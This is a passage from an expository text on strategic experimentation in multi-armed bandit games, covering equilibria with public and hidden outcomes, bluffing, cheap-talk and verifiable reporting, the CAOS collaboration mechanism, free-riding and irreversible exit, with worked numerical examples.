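The firms in this equilibrium eventually learn from each other, since they see each other's results once they start. But their loss from the delay almost exactly offsets their gain from the shared information, much as it did in the war of attrition over a single try. So even when every result is public, PBE does not guarantee players a gain of any fixed positive size. For a given period length, there may be a small gain in every equilibrium, but it vanishes as the periods get shorter.

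How much the players gain depends on which equilibrium they expect. With a noisy trend, a public random draw at the start can produce any average payoff between the worst and the best, so the average gain in a PBE can range from almost nothing to the planner's full gain. The symmetric MPE gives a definite prediction within that range, which in the noisy-trend example is a strict gain for each firm.

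### Reasons to keep using MPE

The efficiency results hold only when players can react quickly. With weekly choices, the tile firms' belief can jump past the solo cutoff in one period, and a noisy trend then works much like a series of separate successes. The theorem also has an odd discontinuity, since adding even a faint informative trend to conclusive successes moves the best stopping point from p_1 to p_2. But a fainter trend moves the belief less in a given time, so the periods must be shorter for it to provide the incentive. A reader applying the result to firms that review their plans once a quarter should first check that a quarter is short enough.

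Hörner and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing time into periods differently might change the results. Their model leaves out bad news that arrives in separate events, such as breakdowns, although they conjecture that efficient equilibria exist in that case too. It also leaves out cases in which the size of a success carries information, but they think including them would make little difference.

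Another difficulty is that the punishment hurts the players who carry it out as much as the one who lapsed. After a lapse, both firms would be better off agreeing to ignore it and carry on. PBE allows the punishment because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, but firms that can talk to each other might find it hard to go through with.

On the other hand, the best PBE requires only simple behaviour as long as nobody deviates. Everybody experiments until the belief falls to a cutoff, then everybody stops. No MPE can have all players doing this, and the better MPE require players to take carefully timed turns. However, Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with conclusive successes in which subjects took turns, as in MPE, and did not follow the common cutoff. The best PBE may therefore not be the better description of what people do, despite its simplicity.

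## Hidden outcomes, when persistence can pass for success

When outcomes are public and successes are conclusive, A has no reason to experiment in order to encourage B. But if outcomes are hidden and A tries the risky arm again, B may conclude that A's last try succeeded, so A may have a reason to try again even after a failure.

Renault and colleagues study this effect in the same alternating game, but each player now sees only the other's choices. They keep the game in rounds because players in continuous time could switch arms instantly to send each other coded messages without losing any payoff. As before, λ is 0.5, m is 4, c is 1, δ is 0.9 and the starting belief is 0.5. Successive failures lower the belief to 0.333, 0.2, 0.111 and 0.059. A lone player stops after three failures, and a planner would stop after four.

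As before, a player who has had a success does best to keep choosing the risky arm, so the open question is what players do when all their own tries have failed.

### At least as many tries, but not endlessly many

With public outcomes, every Nash equilibrium of this example has exactly three tries if the arm is bad. Renault and colleagues prove that with hidden outcomes every Nash equilibrium has at least as many, and that the tries still come to an end. (As before, they set aside starting beliefs from which a run of failures leads exactly to p_1.)

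There cannot be fewer tries. Suppose the players have tried twice and failed both times. Someone who knew this would have a belief of 0.2. B knows that A tried but not whether A succeeded, so B's belief is at least 0.2. At that belief, one more try is worth at least 0.3 to a lone player, so the players cannot have stopped for good.

The tries must end, though this is less obvious, since each player might keep going because the other does and blame their own failures on bad luck. A safe choice reveals that a player has not succeeded, because nobody who had succeeded would make it. In the example, no try is worthwhile below a belief of 0.091, even one that would settle the question, and four failures bring the belief below that. Once the players have made four failed tries, a single safe choice by either of them ends all experimentation.

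The players could then go on forever only if both chose the risky arm every time. But a player who will choose the risky arm whatever happens reveals nothing by doing so. Each player's belief would come to depend almost entirely on their own failures, which would eventually push it below 0.091.

### Experimenting as if alone, then revealing the results

In one Nash equilibrium, each player makes three tries, as a lone player would, and ignores the other. In round 4, A goes on only if it has had a success, so B learns A's results before choosing. If A stops, B goes on only if it has had a success itself, and A can then rejoin in round 5.

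Both players strictly gain. There is a 5.5% chance that the arm is good, all of A's tries fail and at least one of B's succeeds. In that case, a lone player would abandon the good arm, but here A comes back to it. This raises A's expected payoff from 3.189 to 3.548. B gains slightly more because it learns A's results a round sooner.

A threat keeps the players to this plan. If one of them chooses the safe arm too early, the other chooses the risky arm forever, whatever its results. The player who deviated then learns nothing more and can expect at most the solo payoff.

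The same threat can support as many as four tries each, but not five. After three failures, a fourth try loses 0.278 on average if a player counts only their own results. But a player who makes the fourth try also sees the outcome of the other player's four tries, so continuing is worth 0.144 on average. The table compares these equilibria with the earlier results for public outcomes, with each payoff again counted from the player's own first turn.

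| Starting belief 0.5 | Tries if the arm is bad | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 3 each | 3.189 | 3.189 |
| Hidden outcomes, three tries each | 6 | 3.548 | 3.588 |
| Hidden outcomes, four tries each | 8 | 3.248 | 3.268 |
| Public outcomes, A, B and A in turn | 3 | 3.544 | 3.938 |
| Planner, public outcomes | 4 | 3.797 | 3.797 |

The two extra tries take away most of the players' gain. Three public tries are also better for the players than six hidden ones, since A does about equally well and B does much better. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues show that for other parameter values, equilibria of this kind can have about 2.3 times as many tries as a planner would make.

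### Beliefs that make the threat credible

The plan is not part of a sequential equilibrium. Suppose A chooses the safe arm on its first turn. The threat requires B to choose the risky arm forever, even after a long run of failures, and B would do that only if it believed A had already succeeded. Sequential equilibrium rules out that belief, as in the tile example, because A has no results to reveal.

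Once A has made a try, though, sequential equilibrium allows B to draw the strange conclusion that an unexpected safe choice by A proves success. Suppose players sometimes choose the safe arm by mistake, and do so far more often after a success than after a failure. By Bayes' rule, an unexpected safe choice is then evidence of success, and B becomes certain of that success as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. The definition allows this because it doesn't require mistakes to be equally likely after success and failure.

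Renault and colleagues use such beliefs to construct a sequential equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the example, it has the same six tries and the same payoffs as the simple Nash equilibrium. If A skips its first turn, the players swap roles, and A can expect 3.229 instead of 3.548. If B delays its first try by a round, A ignores the delay and B gets 3.531 instead of 3.588. But if a player who has already tried stops too early, the other becomes certain that the arm is good and never stops.

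This belief is implausible because a safe choice after a success lowers the player's expected payoff by 1 in that round. No response from the other player can make up for that loss, since a player who knows the arm is good has no use for more information. A player who has only failed may well want to stop, so B should take A's safe choice as a sign of failure.

Renault and colleagues call beliefs reasonable if they meet two conditions:

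- When a player chooses the safe arm, the other concludes that all of that player's earlier tries failed.
- If the same player goes back to the risky arm on the next turn, the other does not treat this as news.

A reasonable equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium with beliefs of this kind. For any strategies, only one set of beliefs qualifies. Every version of the game has at least one reasonable equilibrium, although the players may have to randomise. Several older refinements imply the same restriction. One is proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make mistakes far less often when those mistakes would lower their payoffs more.

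The restriction eliminates the six-try equilibrium in the example. Just before B's third try, A has made three tries and B has failed twice. B's belief is 0.2, since A would have made those tries in any case. If B now chooses the safe arm, A concludes that B's two tries failed. If A's three tries failed too, A's belief drops to 0.030 and A stops. A's next choice therefore reveals A's results whether B tries or not. B can expect 1.575 from waiting to see them and 1.088 from making the third try first, so B waits.

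### The encouragement cutoff

A player can still bluff when beliefs are reasonable. Suppose A has just tried the risky arm and failed, B has chosen the safe arm, and B expects A to try again only if that try succeeded. If A chooses the safe arm, nobody tries again. If A tries again, B takes this as proof that A succeeded and tries too. A then chooses the safe arm if the new try failed, and learns from B's next choice whether B succeeded.

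Let p be A's belief before the second try. The try earns pλm − c on average. With probability pλ it succeeds, and A earns v in every later round. With probability p(1 − λ)λ, A fails but B succeeds, and A starts earning v one round later still. A is indifferent when

pλm − c + pλ × δv/(1 − δ) + p(1 − λ)λ × δ²v/(1 − δ) = 0.

Since λm = v + c, the first part equals pv − (1 − p)c. Multiplying by 1 − δ and solving for p gives the encouragement cutoff:

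p̂ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + v(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

The solo cutoff p_1 has the same form but leaves out the value of B's try. Here p̂ is about 0.117 and p_1 is 0.154. Between these cutoffs, A would stop if it were alone but will try again if doing so leads B to try.

At a belief of 0.2, for example, the second try is worth 0.3 to A on its own and 0.705 if B follows. At a belief of 0.111, A loses 0.278 on the second try alone. The chance that B will succeed adds only 0.225, so A loses 0.053 by bluffing.

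This differs from Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect, in which A's good results encourage B because B can see them. Here, B responds only to A's persistence, which A can keep up without any good results.

### How many tries a pure equilibrium allows

In any reasonable equilibrium, a player whose belief is below p̂ never tries. At such a belief, bluffing once to get one try from B is not worthwhile. A longer bluff is worth even less, because A's belief falls with each of its own failures and A cannot find out what B's tries have shown while the bluff lasts.

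Experimentation also cannot always end while beliefs are above p̂, provided the starting belief is above p_1. If it did, some player would make a last try and, after a failure, be in exactly the position that defines the cutoff. With a belief above p̂, that player would do better to bluff. In a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, the players' final beliefs are therefore never above p̂ if the arm is bad.

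These two results limit the number of tries. Let N̂ be the number of failures needed to bring the starting belief below p̂. In the example, N̂ is three. A pure reasonable equilibrium must have at least N̂ tries, since after fewer failures the final belief would still be above p̂. It can have at most 2N̂, because a player who has not become convinced of the other's success is at least as pessimistic as their own failures alone would make them, and so stops after at most N̂ failures of their own. If the arm is bad, the total in the example is between three and six.

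Renault and colleagues also compare the total number of tries with the number a planner would choose. The encouragement cutoff comes from comparing the cost of one try with the value of two tries to one player. The joint cutoff comes from comparing that cost with the value of one try to two players. p̂ is always higher than p_2, but two failures are always enough to take a belief from p̂ to below p_2. If a planner would make N tries, a pure reasonable equilibrium has at least N − 2 and at most 2N. N is usually large for patient players, so a shortfall of two hardly matters.

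In the example, the range is narrower than the general bounds suggest. If the players made five or six tries, the player due to make the last one could skip it and still learn the other's results. In the case most favourable to making the last try, that player has failed once and the other has made three tries with unknown results. The last try then loses 0.333 on average, while the information it adds is worth only 0.188. So no pure reasonable equilibrium can have more than four tries here, although the paper's existence results don't establish whether a pure reasonable equilibrium exists at this starting belief.

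At a starting belief of 0.2, there is an equilibrium with a single try. A makes it, and B waits to see whether A goes on. A stops after a failure because continuing as a bluff would lose 0.053. A gets 0.3, the same as playing alone, and B gets 0.9. The possibility of bluffing does not help A here, and only B gains from having somebody to watch.

### More tries than a planner would make

A natural rule is for each player to try whenever their own belief is at least p̂. If all tries fail, each player makes N̂ tries, the largest number possible. The difficulty comes at the last try, when the other player is about to reveal N̂ results anyway.

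Suppose that the other player has made n tries and will reveal their results next, whatever this player does. Another try helps only if all n of those tries failed, so it is worthwhile only at a belief of at least

k_n = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + v(1 − δ + δλ(1 − λ)^n)].

When n = 0, k_n is the solo cutoff. As n grows, k_n rises towards c/(λm), the belief at which the expected immediate payoff from a try equals its cost. Renault and colleagues prove that the natural rule is a reasonable equilibrium exactly when a player who has failed N̂ − 1 times still has a belief of at least k_n, with n = N̂.

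The example fails this test. After two failures the belief is 0.2, below k_3, which is 0.390. No other starting belief would pass, because the belief before the last try is always below 0.210 and even k_1 is 0.235.

The rule works better with impatient players and rare successes. Suppose λ is 0.25, m is 8, c is 1, δ is 0.5 and the starting belief is 0.7. Then p̂ is 0.427, and four failures bring the belief just below it. After three failures, the belief is 0.496, above the required 0.481. Each player therefore makes four tries, for a total of eight, whereas a planner would make five.

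Both players still gain a little from each other. A lone player can expect 0.810, while A gets 0.819 and B gets 0.829. If outcomes were public, they could take turns and stop after four failures in total. They would then make half as many tries as they do with hidden outcomes, and each would get a higher payoff of 0.839.

The players' total number of tries can come arbitrarily close to twice the planner's. While both players keep trying, neither learns anything from the other, so each makes roughly as many tries as a planner would ask of the two together. Renault and colleagues show this with δ fixed at 0.5 and a success probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of tries per player. As n grows, the planner's total becomes nearly n, while the players' total is 2n. The last player is still willing to try, despite all the free information to come, because at that belief the expected payoff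 from the try nearly covers its cost.

### When A must bluff some of the time

Pure reasonable equilibria don't always exist. For example, with the same arm (λ = 0.25, m = 8), but with δ back at 0.9 and a starting belief of 0.25, the solo cutoff is 0.235 and p̂ is 0.173. A tries once, and a failure lowers its belief to 0.2, which is between p̂ and the solo cutoff.

If B expected A to stop after a failure, B would treat a second try as proof of success and join in. A would then gain 0.154 by bluffing, which means trying again after a failure. If B expected A to try again whether or not the first try succeeded, B would learn nothing from the second try and would not respond to it, so A would lose 0.15 by bluffing. Neither expectation can be correct in equilibrium.

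So A bluffs at random. After a failure, A must make a second try with probability 0.254 to keep B indifferent about joining in, and B must respond to a second try with probability 0.494 to keep A indifferent about bluffing. A formula in the December 2025 version of Renault and colleagues' paper would give 0.435 for A's probability. But the formula omits part of what B learns about A's first result from seeing a second try, and at 0.435 B would strictly prefer to wait.

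If the arm is bad, the players try it only once about three-quarters of the time and two or three times otherwise, whereas a planner would try it three times. When A stops after one failure, both players' beliefs are still 0.2, well above p̂, so the result about final beliefs in pure equilibria does not hold here. A gets 0.0625, the same as the solo payoff, because bluffing is worth no more to A than stopping. B gets 0.603.

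This conflict arises for some starting beliefs whenever δ(1 − λ) is above about 0.618, so it is typical of patient players who rarely see a success. Renault and colleagues consider a full description of all reasonable equilibria out of reach. Their lower bound of the planner's number minus two applies only when nobody randomises, so it remains open how far short players may fall in general. In every equilibrium, though, players make at least as many tries when outcomes are hidden as when they are public.

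### One player who knows more from the start

Players can also mislead each other when every result is public, if one of them starts with private information. Dong (2018), in *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, studies this in the continuous-time exponential bandit. Before play starts, one player privately sees a single signal, which is more likely to be favourable if the arm is good. All players then see every choice and reward. Examples include an experienced farmer trying a new fertiliser alongside a novice, or a specialist and a general practitioner prescribing the same new drug.

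To the uninformed player, the lack of successes is bad news about the arm, but if the informed player keeps working at full effort, this suggests that the signal was favourable. Dong defines the informed player's reputation as the probability that the uninformed player gives to a favourable signal.

In the equilibrium that Dong constructs, an informed player with an unfavourable signal imitates one with a favourable signal for a while, then gives up at a random time. The longer the player continues, the less likely it is that they are bluffing, so their reputation, the probability that their signal was favourable, rises. This rise can outweigh the effect of failures on the uninformed player's belief that the arm is good. Suppose half of all good arms produce a favourable signal, only 1% of bad arms do, and the uninformed player's belief starts at 0.23. The informed player's reputation then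 starts at about 0.12. If it has risen to 0.3 by the time failures alone would have lowered the belief to 0.153, the uninformed player's belief is 0.33.

The uninformed player also works harder as time goes on, while the informed player keeps up full effort. In the original model, where both players start with the same information, no Markov equilibrium has this combination without a success. The uninformed player's effort has to rise to keep the bluff going, because an informed player with an unfavourable signal becomes more pessimistic with every failure. Each unit of the other's effort is then worth less to the informed player, who keeps bluffing only if the other supplies more of it. The bluffing happens at beliefs where the pessimistic player would have stopped if the signal had been public, and it can last until that player's belief reaches the joint cutoff.

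In an earlier version with the same title, Dong (2016) explains that the uninformed player and the pessimistic informed player both gain when only one player sees the signal, because together they experiment more than they would if both knew it. An optimistic informed player loses, since the uninformed player holds back at first. But if the signal is precise enough, an optimist has little left to learn and loses little, so the two players' total expected payoff is higher than if both saw the signal. The uninformed player would even turn down a free look at it, because if it were unfavourable they would stop experimenting, and the informed player would then have no reason to continue.

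This equilibrium requires a precise signal that is likely enough to be unfavourable. Dong's welfare comparison also assumes that the players use the symmetric Markov equilibrium whenever they have the same information. That equilibrium involves a lot of free-riding, so it is easy to improve on.

In Zhou (2023), *Strategic Experimentation with Two-sided Private Information*, the payoff of the alternative to the risky arm is the sum of two numbers, and each player knows only one of them. By experimenting, a player suggests that their own number is low, which makes experimenting look more attractive to the other. If both numbers are high, the players may continue past the point where a planner who knew them would stop, since each still thinks the other's number may be low. Zhou finds that both players nevertheless expect higher payoffs than if the numbers were public, because keeping them private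 reduces free-riding. This holds even after each has learned their own number, whereas in Dong's model an informed player with a favourable signal can be worse off.

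## Players who can report their results

When outcomes are hidden, B has to infer A's results from A's choices, and A may mislead B by continuing to experiment after a failure. In practice, B could often ask A. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of two diners with the same tastes who can order a familiar dish or a new one. If the chef is very good, the new dish is sometimes superb. Otherwise, it is never better than average. Each diner sees what the other orders and can ask how it was.

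Whether B can trust the answer depends on the setting. In one setting, players can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, which game theorists call cheap talk. In another, players can prove their results but can also keep them secret. In both settings, players who control what they tell each other can do better than players who automatically see every result.

### Why a player with a success has no reason to lie

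Heidhues and colleagues take their simultaneous-choice game and hide the outcomes, but let each player send the other a message before each round.

A player who has had a success knows that the arm is good and will use it from then on. The other player's beliefs and actions can't change the successful player's payoff, so the successful player loses nothing by telling the truth.

In the equilibria that Heidhues and colleagues construct, a player who has only failed gains nothing by falsely claiming a success. Player A might make such a claim to get B to try the risky arm, hoping to learn from B's results without experimenting. But B believes the claim so firmly that B uses the risky arm forever, whatever its own results. A then learns nothing from B, because B's choices reveal nothing and B has no reason to report anything more.

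Players can therefore report truthfully after every round, which recreates any equilibrium of the game with public outcomes. So hidden outcomes need not hurt players who can talk. They can also gain by reporting less often.

### Saving the report for later

With the same arm as before (λ = 0.5, m = 4, c = 1, δ = 0.9) and a starting belief of 0.5, a planner would have both players try in rounds 1 and 2, and stop if all four tries failed.

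When outcomes are public, the players don't follow this plan. After two failures the belief is 0.2, and each player would then rather hold back (worth 0.9) than try alongside the other (worth 0.75).

Now suppose that outcomes are hidden and the players agree on the following timing.

1. In round 1, both try the risky arm.
2. In round 2, both try again, without having said anything about their first results.
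3. Before round 3, each reports whether it has had a success. If either has, both use the risky arm for good. Otherwise both stop.

After a failure in round 1, A knows only its own result, so its belief that the arm is good is 1/3. There is a 1/6 chance that B has already succeeded, in which case the arm is good and A gains 1 on average by using it in round 2. There is a 5/6 chance that B failed too, in which case A would do better by 0.15 if it held back. A can't tell which case it is in, so it has to weigh both, and using the arm comes out ahead by 1/6 − 5/6 × 0.15, or about 0.04.

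This is why withholding information can make both players better off. If A knew that B had failed, A would hold back, and B would do the same if B knew that A had failed. When neither knows the other's result, both keep trying in the case where a planner needs them to.

The delay also doesn't lower payoffs, because a player who has succeeded uses the risky arm in round 2 anyway, and so does the other player. Each therefore gets 3.797, the planner's payoff, compared with 3.557 in the symmetric equilibrium with public outcomes and 3.189 for a lone player.

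If A holds back in round 1, B reports its first result before round 2, and the two then continue as they would with public outcomes. A's expected payoff from holding back is 3.544, which is less than it can expect from trying.

Both players do better here than in the symmetric equilibrium with public outcomes, but not necessarily better than in every equilibrium with public outcomes. If outcomes were public and A always had to make the last try, B could get 3.881 and A only 3.544.

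A similar effect appears in innovation contests. Renault and colleagues report that Halac and co-authors found conditions under which an organiser does best by hiding contestants' successes.

### When the planner's choice is an equilibrium

The published version of Heidhues and colleagues' paper gives the general result that if the players start out optimistic enough and the success probability is not too high, the best plan in which both players act alike is a sequential equilibrium, and therefore also a PBE. Messages with only two possible values are enough. Requiring both players to act alike lowers payoffs only slightly, since a planner without this restriction would have one player experiment alone in at most one round.

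The 2012 draft shows the role of optimism most clearly. A player who hears nothing learns from one try a round, while a planner who sees both players' results learns from two, so the player's belief falls more slowly. If it starts high enough, a try still covers its cost on average in every round up to the report, and nobody has a reason to hold back. For the arm in the example, the draft's condition requires a starting belief of at least 0.889, though the late report already works at 0.5.

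The draft limits the success probability only when there are more than two players, while the published version makes such a limit a condition of the main result. When successes are likely, a single failure is very discouraging, which makes it harder to keep players experimenting until the report. In the one-try game, nothing is left to settle after the first batch, so delaying the news has no benefit.

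Larger groups can make the delay easier to sustain, because a planner who sees more results per round stops after fewer rounds, while each player's own belief falls no faster than in a smaller group.

The draft also considers the harsher threat from the game without messages. If A holds back after the first round, B becomes certain that A has succeeded and never stops using the risky arm. With this threat, the planner's plan is an equilibrium at any starting belief above the joint cutoff if the rounds are short enough. In the earlier continuous-time example with a belief of 0.3, each player's payoff would approach the planner's 1.145, compared with 1.131 in the best PBE with public outcomes.

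However, the belief behind this threat is still just as implausible. If B instead takes a safe choice as a sign of failure, shorter rounds don't relax the condition on optimism, because each failure carries less information and a player's belief takes about as long to fall as before. In the continuous-time example, the draft's construction would need a starting belief of about 0.92.

A research project may produce an impossibility result, which proves that the risky arm is bad. When such results are possible, Heidhues and colleagues have the players announce them at once and hold back only their successes. A player who knows the arm is bad gains nothing from further tries, so it has no reason to conceal the discovery.

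### When the announcer goes back to the safe arm

Truth-telling in these equilibria depends on B continuing to believe A's claim of success even if A then returns to the safe arm. Renault and colleagues object that a player who had really succeeded would never choose the safe arm, so B should conclude that the claim was false.

In the example, this objection undermines the final report. Suppose both players have failed twice, and A claims a success before round 3. B truthfully reports none, so A knows that all four tries failed. A chooses the safe arm, while B tries the risky one because it believes A. If B then realizes that A lied, it will continue in round 4 only if its latest try succeeded, in which case A can copy it from round 5. A gains 0.24 by lying and nothing by telling the truth, while B loses 0.62 on average from the lie. If B had succeeded, the lie would not have harmed A. A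 would therefore always lie after two failures, so B would have no reason to trust A's report.

A late report can be beneficial without B's stubborn belief, which is needed only because messages are free and unverifiable. If players can prove their successes, they can't falsely claim one, and Heidhues and colleagues note that their constructions still work. The late report in the example is then an equilibrium even if B takes every unexpected safe choice as a sign of failure.

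Players could also report through their choices. In round 3, each would use the risky arm only if they had already had a success with it. To make a false claim, a player would then have to use a try on the risky arm. After two failures, A would expect 1.07 from bluffing and 1.35 from choosing the safe arm, so A would report honestly. A player whose own tries have all failed learns of the other's success one round later, which lowers each player's payoff from 3.797 to 3.721.

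To turn this into a full equilibrium, we would also have to specify what the players do if somebody holds back in round 1. Messages make that easy, because the players can continue as if outcomes were public. Without messages, they would face all the difficulties of inferring results from one another's choices.

### Results that players can prove or withhold

*Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies players who can prove their choices and rewards but can also keep them secret. For example, hospitals might share data from clinical trials, or AI agents might share what they have learned from similar tasks. The players can't pay one another or sign binding contracts. There can be any number of players and arms, the players know which round is last, and all rounds count equally.

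Their mechanism, CAOS (Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping), starts from two plans. The group plan assigns each member an arm based on everything the group has learned. The solo plan is the best plan for a player with nobody to watch. Each round has six steps.

1. Every member compares the expected payoff from staying in the group with the expected payoff from leaving and following the solo plan.
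2. A member who would not gain by staying leaves for good and shares nothing from then on.
3. The remaining members choose the arms that the group plan prescribes.
4. They show one another which arms they chose.
5. Those whose choices matched the plan show one another their rewards.
6. Each of them forwards the rewards it has received to all the others who passed the check.

To make the comparison in the first step, members must forecast who else will stay. They work backwards from the last round and look for the largest group in which everybody would strictly gain by continuing, which is the "optimistic" part. This calculation can be very long, so Barnea and colleagues also offer a simpler version that considers only the whole group or no group, which means that one departure ends the cooperation.

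Members stay only if they expect more than from the solo plan, so everyone who joins in the first round strictly gains.

### Why members show their choices first

If members told each other their rewards before checking each other's choices, player A could choose the arm that looked best for the current round, collect the results of everyone else's experiments, and then leave the group.

The running example shows how much the order matters, although it has discounting and no last round. After two failed tries in round 1, the belief is 0.2. Under the group plan, both players try again, which is worth 0.75 to A. If rewards came first, A could hold back, see B's result and expect 0.9. If choices come first, B sees that A held back and shows A nothing. A is then on its own, which is worth at most 0.3, so A prefers to try.

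It also matters that an excluded player can't see the others' later choices. If A could still see which arm B used in round 3, it would learn whether B's second try had succeeded. Holding back would then be worth 0.81 to A, again more than 0.75. In Barnea and colleagues' model, players can hide their choices as well as their rewards, so exclusion cuts off both sources of information.

Under these rules, the two players in the example follow the planner's plan and share their results after every round. The table gives each player's payoff when both choose at the same time.

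| Starting belief 0.5 | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Alone | 3.189 |
| All results public, symmetric equilibrium | 3.557 |
| Free messages, one report before round 3 | 3.797 |
| Choices checked, then results exchanged | 3.797 |
| Planner | 3.797 |

Free messages sustain the planner's plan by making each player wait for information. CAOS gives members the information immediately, but only if they have done their share of the experimenting.

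### What Barnea and colleagues prove

Their first theorem is that CAOS is a Nash equilibrium. A member who chooses the wrong arm receives no rewards from the others that round and is alone from then on. Staying is at least as good as being alone, by the first step, so choosing the wrong arm can't be an improvement.

A member also gains nothing by choosing the right arm and then concealing its reward. By then, the member has already made the sacrifice the experiment requires. Sharing the result requires no further sacrifice and preserves the option of leaving next round.

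The forwarding step prevents a subtler manipulation. If A could show a reward to B but not to C, B and C would hold different beliefs and might disagree about whether the group was still worthwhile. Because members forward everything, they all start the next round with the same information and reach the same forecast.

A Nash equilibrium places few limits on what players do after someone breaks the rules. For instance, a player who has left might secretly share results with one member but not another, and nobody can prove that a message was never sent. Barnea and colleagues therefore add a stage at the start of each round in which every player says whether it knows of any past violation. If any player reports one, all players switch to the solo plan and stop sharing for good.

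This works because at least two players know about every relevant violation: the player who committed it and one who received, or failed to receive, a message. If one of them is going to report it, the other gains nothing by denying it. The final fallback is also stable, because a player can do no better than follow the solo plan when nobody else shares anything.

Barnea and colleagues call the extended version a subgame perfect equilibrium, by which they mean that no player can gain by deviating after any history. They don't specify what players believe about one another's private information after a violation, so they have not stated the result as a PBE. The punishment also hurts innocent members. Two players who knew of a minor violation would often be better off agreeing to keep quiet about it.

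### How much the group learns

Barnea and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected total reward a player loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. They average it over the prior belief about the arms. Since no plan can change the rewards of the best arm, minimising regret is the same as maximising expected reward.

If the group plan always assigns every player the same arm, each player's regret under CAOS is no higher than it would be if all players followed the plan unselfishly. Let N be the number of players, K the number of arms, T the number of rounds and Δ the gap in average reward between the best arm and an inferior one. Two standard plans then give these bounds, up to constant factors.

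- Upper confidence bound (UCB) chooses the arm with the highest plausible average. Its regret is at most log T/(NΔ), added up over the inferior arms, plus K.
- Thompson sampling draws a possible set of averages from the current belief and chooses the arm that is best in that draw. Its regret is at most √(KT/N) plus K, also leaving out logarithmic factors.

A group of 100 players thus reduces the main term to a hundredth for UCB and a tenth for Thompson sampling. The extra K comes from all members choosing the same arm, so each has to try every arm. The UCB bound must also be averaged over the prior. With a uniform prior, very small gaps are common enough to make the average of 1/Δ infinite. The UCB bound is then uninformative, so the Thompson sampling bound is more useful.

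A group can learn faster if its plan gives members different arms, but some members may have to do the less rewarding work. Suppose a lone player's regret is R, and under the group plan one member drawn at random bears a regret of 2R while the others share another 2R equally. Before the draw, each member of a large group expects a regret below R. But the member who is drawn would rather leave and bear only R. The next member drawn also leaves, and so on until all the players are alone.

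For such plans, Barnea and colleagues prove only that no player's regret exceeds that of an imaginary player who gets the group's worst assignment in every round. This weaker guarantee is still enough for some useful plans, such as successive elimination, which divides the remaining arms among the members and drops an arm once the results show it is inferior. The plan's regret is at most about K log T/(NΔ), where Δ is now the smallest gap, and can be lower than K because no member has to try every arm.

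### How little a free-rider loses when sharing is automatic

Members of a group would have little reason to do their share of the experimenting if they could see all of one another's results. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) measured this temptation to free-ride in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*. They compared a self-reliant player, who learns only from its own results, with a free-rider, who watches the others.

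A self-reliant player's regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the player has to keep checking whether an arm that looks inferior is really better. That logarithm doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. The free-rider's regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

The free-rider doesn't even need to see rewards. If the other player uses a standard version of UCB, the free-rider can choose the arm that player has used most often so far. A sensible learner rarely uses inferior arms, so the best arm soon becomes the most used with very high probability.

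Copying is less reliable if the other player sometimes behaves strangely. Jung and colleagues describe a player who usually follows UCB but occasionally spends a very long stretch on the arm that looks worst. These stretches are rare enough that the player's own regret still grows only logarithmically, but they mislead anyone who copies its choices. A free-rider who also sees the rewards can avoid being misled.

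These results don't describe an equilibrium, since the self-reliant player explores regardless of who is watching. If every player waited to copy the others, nobody would learn anything. But the results show why a group can't discipline a free-rider just by hiding the group's rewards, as long as the free-rider can see the group's choices and wants the same things.

Free-riding becomes harder when players want different things. One diner may care about quiet and another about vegetarian dishes, so the same restaurant may not suit both. Jung and colleagues show that a free-rider may then need to know both the others' preferences and their rewards to keep its regret below a fixed limit. If it lacks either, its regret can grow logarithmically, as it would for a player learning alone.

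## When giving up is final

In the games so far, a player could drop the risky arm, watch the others for a while and then take it up again. Sometimes returning to it is impossible or too expensive. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2004), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, give the example of fishing crews at night. Each crew can see which other boats are still out, but not what is in their nets, and a crew that has gone home does not set out again.

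Making exit final doesn't hurt a lone player, who would never go back to the risky arm after switching to the safe one anyway. With several players, the rule removes the usual way to free-ride, because a player who has left can't act on what the others discover. The only way to benefit from their experiments is to keep experimenting too, forgoing the safe arm's payoff.

When outcomes are hidden and successes are conclusive, leaving still proves failure, and the longer a player stays, the more likely they are to have succeeded. Threats are much weaker, because the other players cannot hurt someone who has left and cannot tell someone who stays too long from someone who has succeeded.

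### Two players who see only each other's exits

For the continuous-time arm from earlier, suppose the safe arm pays 1 per unit of time, a good risky arm produces successes worth 4 each at rate λ = 0.5, and the discount rate is 0.1, so the solo cutoff p_1 is 1/7. If the starting belief is 0.25, a lone player leaves after 1.39 units of time without a success, and a good arm has a 50% chance of producing one by then. The solo payoff is 1.044 per unit of time.

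*On games of strategic experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2013) compares hidden and public outcomes in a two-player game of this kind. In that paper, the players' arms may differ in quality, but here both arms have the same quality.

In one equilibrium with hidden outcomes, A leaves at time 1.39 unless it has had a success, and B waits to see what A does. If A leaves, B's belief drops from 1/7 to 1/13 and B leaves at once. If A stays, it must have succeeded, so B stays for good. A gets its solo payoff of 1.044 and B gets 1.099. Without a success, A would gain nothing by staying longer to watch B, because B would take this as proof of success and never leave.

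In the symmetric equilibrium, each unsuccessful player leaves at a random time after 1.39. A player's own failures are bad news, but the other player's continued presence is good news, and the two must balance exactly. Each player's belief then stays at 1/7 while both remain. If T is the time at which a lone player would leave, this requires each unsuccessful player to leave at the rate

λ / (1 − e^(−λ(2t − T)))

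at time t. In the example, the rate is 1 at first and falls towards 0.5. As soon as one player leaves, the other follows if it has had no success.

If the arm is bad, the two players stay with it until time 2.08 on average, 0.69 longer than they would alone. If it is good, the chance that a player gives it up falls from 50% to 33%. The loss from staying longer with a bad arm cancels the gain from giving up a good one less often, so each player gets 1.044, the same as they would alone.

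There can also be equilibria in which A and B take turns having a chance to leave. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010) prove in the working-paper version that in every equilibrium of this game, a player leaves only when their belief equals the solo cutoff. Watching the other player changes how long a player takes to reach that belief.

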